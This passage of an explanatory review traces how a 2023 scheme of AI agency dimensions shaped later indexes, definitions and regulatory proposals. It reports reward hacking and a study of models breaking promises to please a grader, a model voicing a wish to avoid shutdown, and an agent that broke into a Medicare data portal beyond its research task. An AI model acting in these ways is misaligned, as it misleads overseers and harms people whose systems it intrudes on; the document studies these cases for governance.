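Alternatively, power might become concentrated among the "coding elite", Burrell and Fourcade's name for a loose network of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors. Large companies would probably profit most from agentic systems, because industry produces most large-scale machine-learning results and scale is a main route to greater agency. They could also extend software into work it could not previously do, such as running a business. Their advantage comes from the cost of training, so an expensive system with little agency would favour them too. The spread into new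 work does depend on agency, because a system that needs constant direction can't run a business.

Whether power becomes concentrated or is lost depends largely on how well builders can control their systems. Chan and colleagues consider both outcomes possible and don't estimate the likelihood of either.

### Reward hacking and instrumental goals

Some harms may come from behaviour that developers don't foresee. Developers trained a system to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, and it left the course and drove in circles forever because this earned more points than finishing the race. This is reward hacking, and it follows from the combination of goal-directedness and underspecification, because the system pursued only the score and its developers hadn't specified a route. A more capable system can be worse in this respect, since it is better at finding high scores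 that its designers overlooked. Chan et al. point out that designers may know this and still deploy a system in finance or health care if other people will bear the harm.

A system pursues instrumental goals because they help it achieve another goal. Money and influence help with almost anything, so systems with very different tasks might all seek them. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth or to try to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues treated this as early evidence but warned that expressing a desire is different from acting on it.

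*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run were serving their developers or their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The same behavior usually satisfies both, so the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

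| Stage of training | Copy taught that the grader rewards finishing | Copy taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In a set of coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences, but its response to documents that set other parties' preferences against each other changed comparatively little. This suggests that it had not simply become better at learning from documents.

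The experiment is much stronger evidence than the statements Perez and colleagues collected, because the researchers changed a model's belief and observed a change in its behaviour. It supports the claim that training for reward can produce a goal the developers didn't intend. The versions they tested had no safety training, though, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The experiment also doesn't show whether such models seek power. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two.

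### A harm that came at once

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This was the clearest case that year of an agentic system doing something harmful, and it was neither systemic nor slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the prime minister likewise said that it was not believed to have accessed personal information, as reported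 in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Agency was plainly part of the cause. The agent was given a research task, chose to break into the server to complete it, and kept trying after its first attempt failed. A search engine given the same request would have returned some links. But the server also had a security flaw, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. An equally agentic system with better safeguards might have stopped after the first failed attempt, so we can't tell from the breach how much risk agency adds by itself.

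The Medicare breach is still far easier to trace than a rise in rents or a change in someone's taste. OpenAI could find the run and list what the agent had done to the server. To blame software for higher rents, an economist has to estimate what landlords would have charged without it. Even so, the breach went unreported for almost twelve weeks. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day.

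## How later governance work used and changed the scheme

Chan and colleagues end the 2023 paper with a list of remedies, two of which depend on the four dimensions. One is metrics that would relate agency to harm. The other is a threshold of agency above which society might bar a system from certain sectors. The sectors they name are energy, health care, finance, criminal justice and the military.

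The other remedies would work without a definition of agency. Governments could limit the computing power that developers use, though tracking it would threaten privacy. An "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the US drug regulator, could examine each system before release. Developers could publish "reward reports" on what their systems appear to optimise. Since audits usually need a deployed system, Chan et al. also recommend small trials and simulations before deployment. They warn that finding no harm in a trial doesn't prove a system safe, especially since slow harms may appear only after a short trial has ended.

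Alan Chan's later papers address different problems. *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*, both from 2024, are about letting outsiders see what agents do and tell which one they are dealing with. A 2025 paper concerns infrastructure for agents that interact with one another. This work didn't need a scale of agency, because an identifier is useful however much agency an agent has.

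### Two editions of the AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents that people can already use, applied the four dimensions most fully. In the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (*The AI Agent Index*, 2025) documented 67 systems available at the end of 2024. Like Chan et al., they declined to define an agent. They required each system to show some combination of the four dimensions "to some significant degree".

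The Index used ChatGPT-4o, which could hold an open-ended conversation and search the web, as its baseline. It left out products without meaningfully more agency than that, such as IBM WatsonX and Vonage's virtual assistant. This approach fits a scheme that treats agency as a matter of degree, because a rater only has to compare two products. The drawback is that the baseline changes over time. A year later, the Index included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

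Casper and colleagues also reworded the definitions. Their definition of goal-directedness doesn't require a "quantifiable" objective, and they define long-term planning as making plans and carrying them out step by step, with no mention of prediction. The second change excludes the climate model, which seemed to count as a planner under the original wording.

Casper and colleagues also used criteria other than the four dimensions to decide which systems to include. They required versatility, which excluded tools that handle only one kind of task, such as fixing reported problems in code. They also excluded AutoGPT because it was a framework for building agents, although Chan et al. had used it as an example of growing agency. More importantly, none of the 33 fields on each system's card rates it on the four dimensions. Readers can learn that only 13 of the 67 systems had a public safety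 policy, but not whether the more agentic systems were more or less likely to have one.

For the second edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, replaced the four dimensions with four new criteria, citing the 2023 paper under each. One of them, Yawen Duan, had co-written that paper. A system now has to meet all four criteria:

- **Autonomy:** It must reach level 2 on a five-level scale that names each level after the user's role, from operator to observer. At level 2, the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together.
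- **Goal complexity:** It must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, starting from a high-level task.
- **Environmental interaction:** It must have write access to a computer and choose its own tools.
- **Generality:** It must cope with underspecified instructions and adapt to new, related tasks. This criterion has no numerical threshold.

The second edition included 30 of 95 candidates, down from 67 systems in the first. A higher bar for agency explains at most part of the drop, because systems also had to be general-purpose, work without much setup, and either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Most systems in the first edition were specialized, with 50 of the 67 built for software engineering or computer use, whereas the second excluded tools that can only write code.

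| 2023 dimension | Where it went in the second edition | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Goal complexity and generality | Credit for finding new methods in one narrow field, as AlphaGo did |
| Directness of impact | Autonomy and environmental interaction | Effects that need no choice of tools, such as a recommender's effect on taste |
| Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | How strongly a system pursues one measurable objective |
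| Long-term planning | Goal complexity | The length of time involved, since three tool calls may take seconds |

Splitting directness in two is an improvement because it separates what an agent can do from whether it needs permission to do it. For example, an agent may be able to delete files but need permission each time. The new criteria's thresholds are also easier to check than the original definitions.

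A recommender trained by reinforcement learning would fail the new criteria, because it does only one task and has no tools to choose from. Such recommenders were among the 2023 paper's best examples of systems that might do slow, widespread harm. The new criteria suit a catalogue of what companies sell as agents, but they are a poor guide to where that kind of harm will come from.

The second edition of the AI Agent Index records each system's level of autonomy. According to the Index's website, browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5, while business agents go from levels 1 and 2 during design to levels 3 to 5 in use. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four have any disclosed safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents. This is close to the comparison Chan et al. wanted to make possible, though it relates autonomy to disclosure and not yet to harm.

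### Rival lists

In December 2023, six months after Chan et al. presented their four dimensions, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper divides "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. It cites Chan et al. for the term "agentic AI systems" but doesn't credit them with any of the components. It also cites them beside an example about self-driving cars, apparently by mistake.

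"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" (Shavit et al., 2023) includes capability in its definition of agenticness. Shavit et al. maintain that agenticness is distinct from performance and generality, yet they define goal complexity by how hard a goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A program that answers questions about law and programming therefore rates higher on goal complexity than a simple text classifier, even if a person has to act on every answer. The two could rate equally on Chan et al.'s directness of impact.

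The list also has little effect on Shavit and colleagues' recommendations. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept control of the money. None of these precautions requires measuring agenticness, and Shavit and colleagues think that many or all of their practices would apply under other definitions.

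The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, acknowledges the 2023 paper more fully. Its workshop report, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), names the paper and OpenAI's white paper among the work it drew on. Chan also took part in the workshop. The report's four characteristics are goal complexity, environment complexity, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action. The last two are close to Chan et al.'s underspecification and directness of impact, respectively.

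They illustrate the scheme with hacking. A chatbot that advises a human hacker has little agency, a system that wins a staged hacking contest by itself has more, and one that carries out a real intrusion has the most. OpenAI's agent came close to the last case when it broke into the Medicare portal, although its task was research.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They compare seven earlier definitions of agents, including OpenAI's but not Chan et al.'s, and cite the 2023 paper only on safety. Efficacy addresses a weakness in directness of impact, which treats switching off a lamp and switching off a power station alike. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters:

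| Agent's causal impact | Simulated environment | Environment reached through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The table has no obvious place for an agent that acts directly online, such as the financial system Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention, which executes trades worth millions by itself. That system trades in a real market without a human intermediary and handles no physical objects. The same goes for the agent in the Medicare breach and for most agents in the Index.

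For Chan et al., underspecification concerns the method for reaching a goal, so a system can have some degree of it even when the goal is perfectly clear. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, mention underspecification only at their highest level of goal complexity, where an agent can interpret underspecified objectives and generate its own goals.

These lists have overlapping contributors, so their similarity does not show that independent researchers keep discovering the same properties. Iason Gabriel, Cullen O'Keefe and Noam Kolt all co-wrote the CSET report. O'Keefe had already worked on OpenAI's white paper, and Kolt worked on both editions of the Index.

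### A minimum for agents

All these lists treat agency as a matter of degree. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, does too, but adds minimum requirements. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and maintain some representation of the environment's state. Bent then rates systems that meet these requirements on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent credits Chan et al. and OpenAI, among others, as sources for both the requirements and the rating dimensions.

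Bent wants a minimum level of agency for calling a system an agent, because researchers and companies use the word for such different things that they can't compare results, and policymakers may adopt a bad definition. If agency is only a spectrum, with no minimum, a thermostat has very little agency, but a company can still call it an agent.

The minimum is harder to apply than it looks. Bent says old-fashioned expert systems fall below it partly because they can't learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements, and a robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience still qualifies. Bent excludes many recommenders on the grounds that they merely match statistical patterns. A regulator who used this minimum to decide which systems to examine would have to examine the vacuum cleaner but could ignore a recommender with millions of users.

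Researchers don't seem to have settled on a standard list, since two papers from autumn 2026 use different ones. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and active in open environments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses delegated authority, temporal persistence and environmental coupling. Delegated authority covers what a system may change and who must authorise it, which the 2023 definitions leave out. Environmental coupling includes live digital services, so it would cover the trading system.

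### Metrics that measure skill

Researchers have answered the call for metrics only in part. Apart from formal measures of goal-directedness, much of what exists measures how well a system performs. Lassiter and Bent collect metrics and benchmarks for Bent's five dimensions in a public resource, the Agent Compendium. One of them, the Tool Dexterity Index by AlShikh and colleagues, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, takes away 1 for misusing a tool and 0.5 for ignoring a better one, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that makes seven good choices in ten, misuses a tool twice and ignores a better one once scores

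(7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45

Scores based on how well an agent performs are useful to a customer choosing a product. They are a poor measure of directness of impact, because an agent that deletes the wrong files affects the world as directly as one that deletes the right ones. If researchers used such scores to test whether harm rises with agency, they would count error-prone agents as less agentic and record some of the harm from those agents' mistakes under low agency.

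### From a threshold to a ceiling

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, also argue that benchmarks confuse agency with intelligence, and they want to regulate agency itself. They would set limits by sector, much as Chan et al. suggested, and ban the development or deployment of any system above a hard ceiling. They would also require tests before release and let insurers charge more for systems with more agency.

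The later paper cites the 2023 paper only as one of several accounts of agency in computer science, and its own three dimensions are different. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails. A regulator could cap each dimension separately, so it would not need weights for combining them, which the 2023 scheme lacks.

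The caps would need a way of measuring these dimensions, which Boddy and Joseph have only proposed. They would train probes to read each dimension from a language model's internal activity, then adjust it with "agency sliders":

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activity at a chosen layer of the model, v is a probe's direction for, say, persistence, and α is the strength of the adjustment. They would calibrate α so that α = 1 moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation. They report no experiment and say that the approach needs empirical validation. In the work on GPT-OSS-20B, changing the model's activity at a single layer didn't alter its moves, which is one reason for caution.

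Even a slider that worked would not change directness of impact, which depends on the tools and passwords people give the system. A model with every slider set low could still empty a bank account by mistake if it had the login.

Boddy and Joseph's example also shows how hard it would be to choose the limits. For critical infrastructure, they suggest low preference rigidity and low independence, but high persistence for reliability. The agent in the Medicare breach was persistent in this sense. High persistence would be acceptable only if low independence reliably made the agent stop and ask before trying something new.

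A simpler proposal is to cap autonomy alone. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite, argue against developing fully autonomous agents at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are a little more permissive and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it dependably does what people intend. On their scale, full autonomy is level 5, at which a system does every task without oversight. A ban on level 5 would still permit level 4, at which an agent does everything by itself under certain conditions, and that would be enough for many companies.

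### Citations and official definitions

A citation of the 2023 paper often does not mean that the citing work used its dimensions. For example, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defines agentic AI as systems that plan and carry out their own sequence of actions, calling on other systems and changing those systems' state. It cites Chan et al. only for the point that this adds risk, because errors can spread into records and later decisions.

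*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, finds two main approaches to agentic AI, one treating it as an autonomous system or tool for achieving goals and the other as a moral agent acting for a principal. Chan et al. also draw on the principal-agent relationship but deliberately leave out moral agency. Their four dimensions were meant to rank systems by how agentic they are, and neither approach depends on such a ranking.

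Official texts have mostly classified AI by criteria other than the four dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the EU AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, classify systems by their overall risk. They think both could address the properties of agents more fully. Chan et al. had made a similar complaint about the draft Act two years earlier.

Singapore's January 2026 framework addresses agentic AI by name and, according to the review, defines it as any system that uses AI agents to plan several steps towards a set goal. Planning and goals resemble two of the four dimensions, but both were common in definitions of agents long before 2023, so the wording is not evidence that the scheme influenced it. The definition omits the other two dimensions and does not distinguish degrees of agency, so it would apply equally to an agent that needs a clerk's approval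 for every payment and one that pays by itself.
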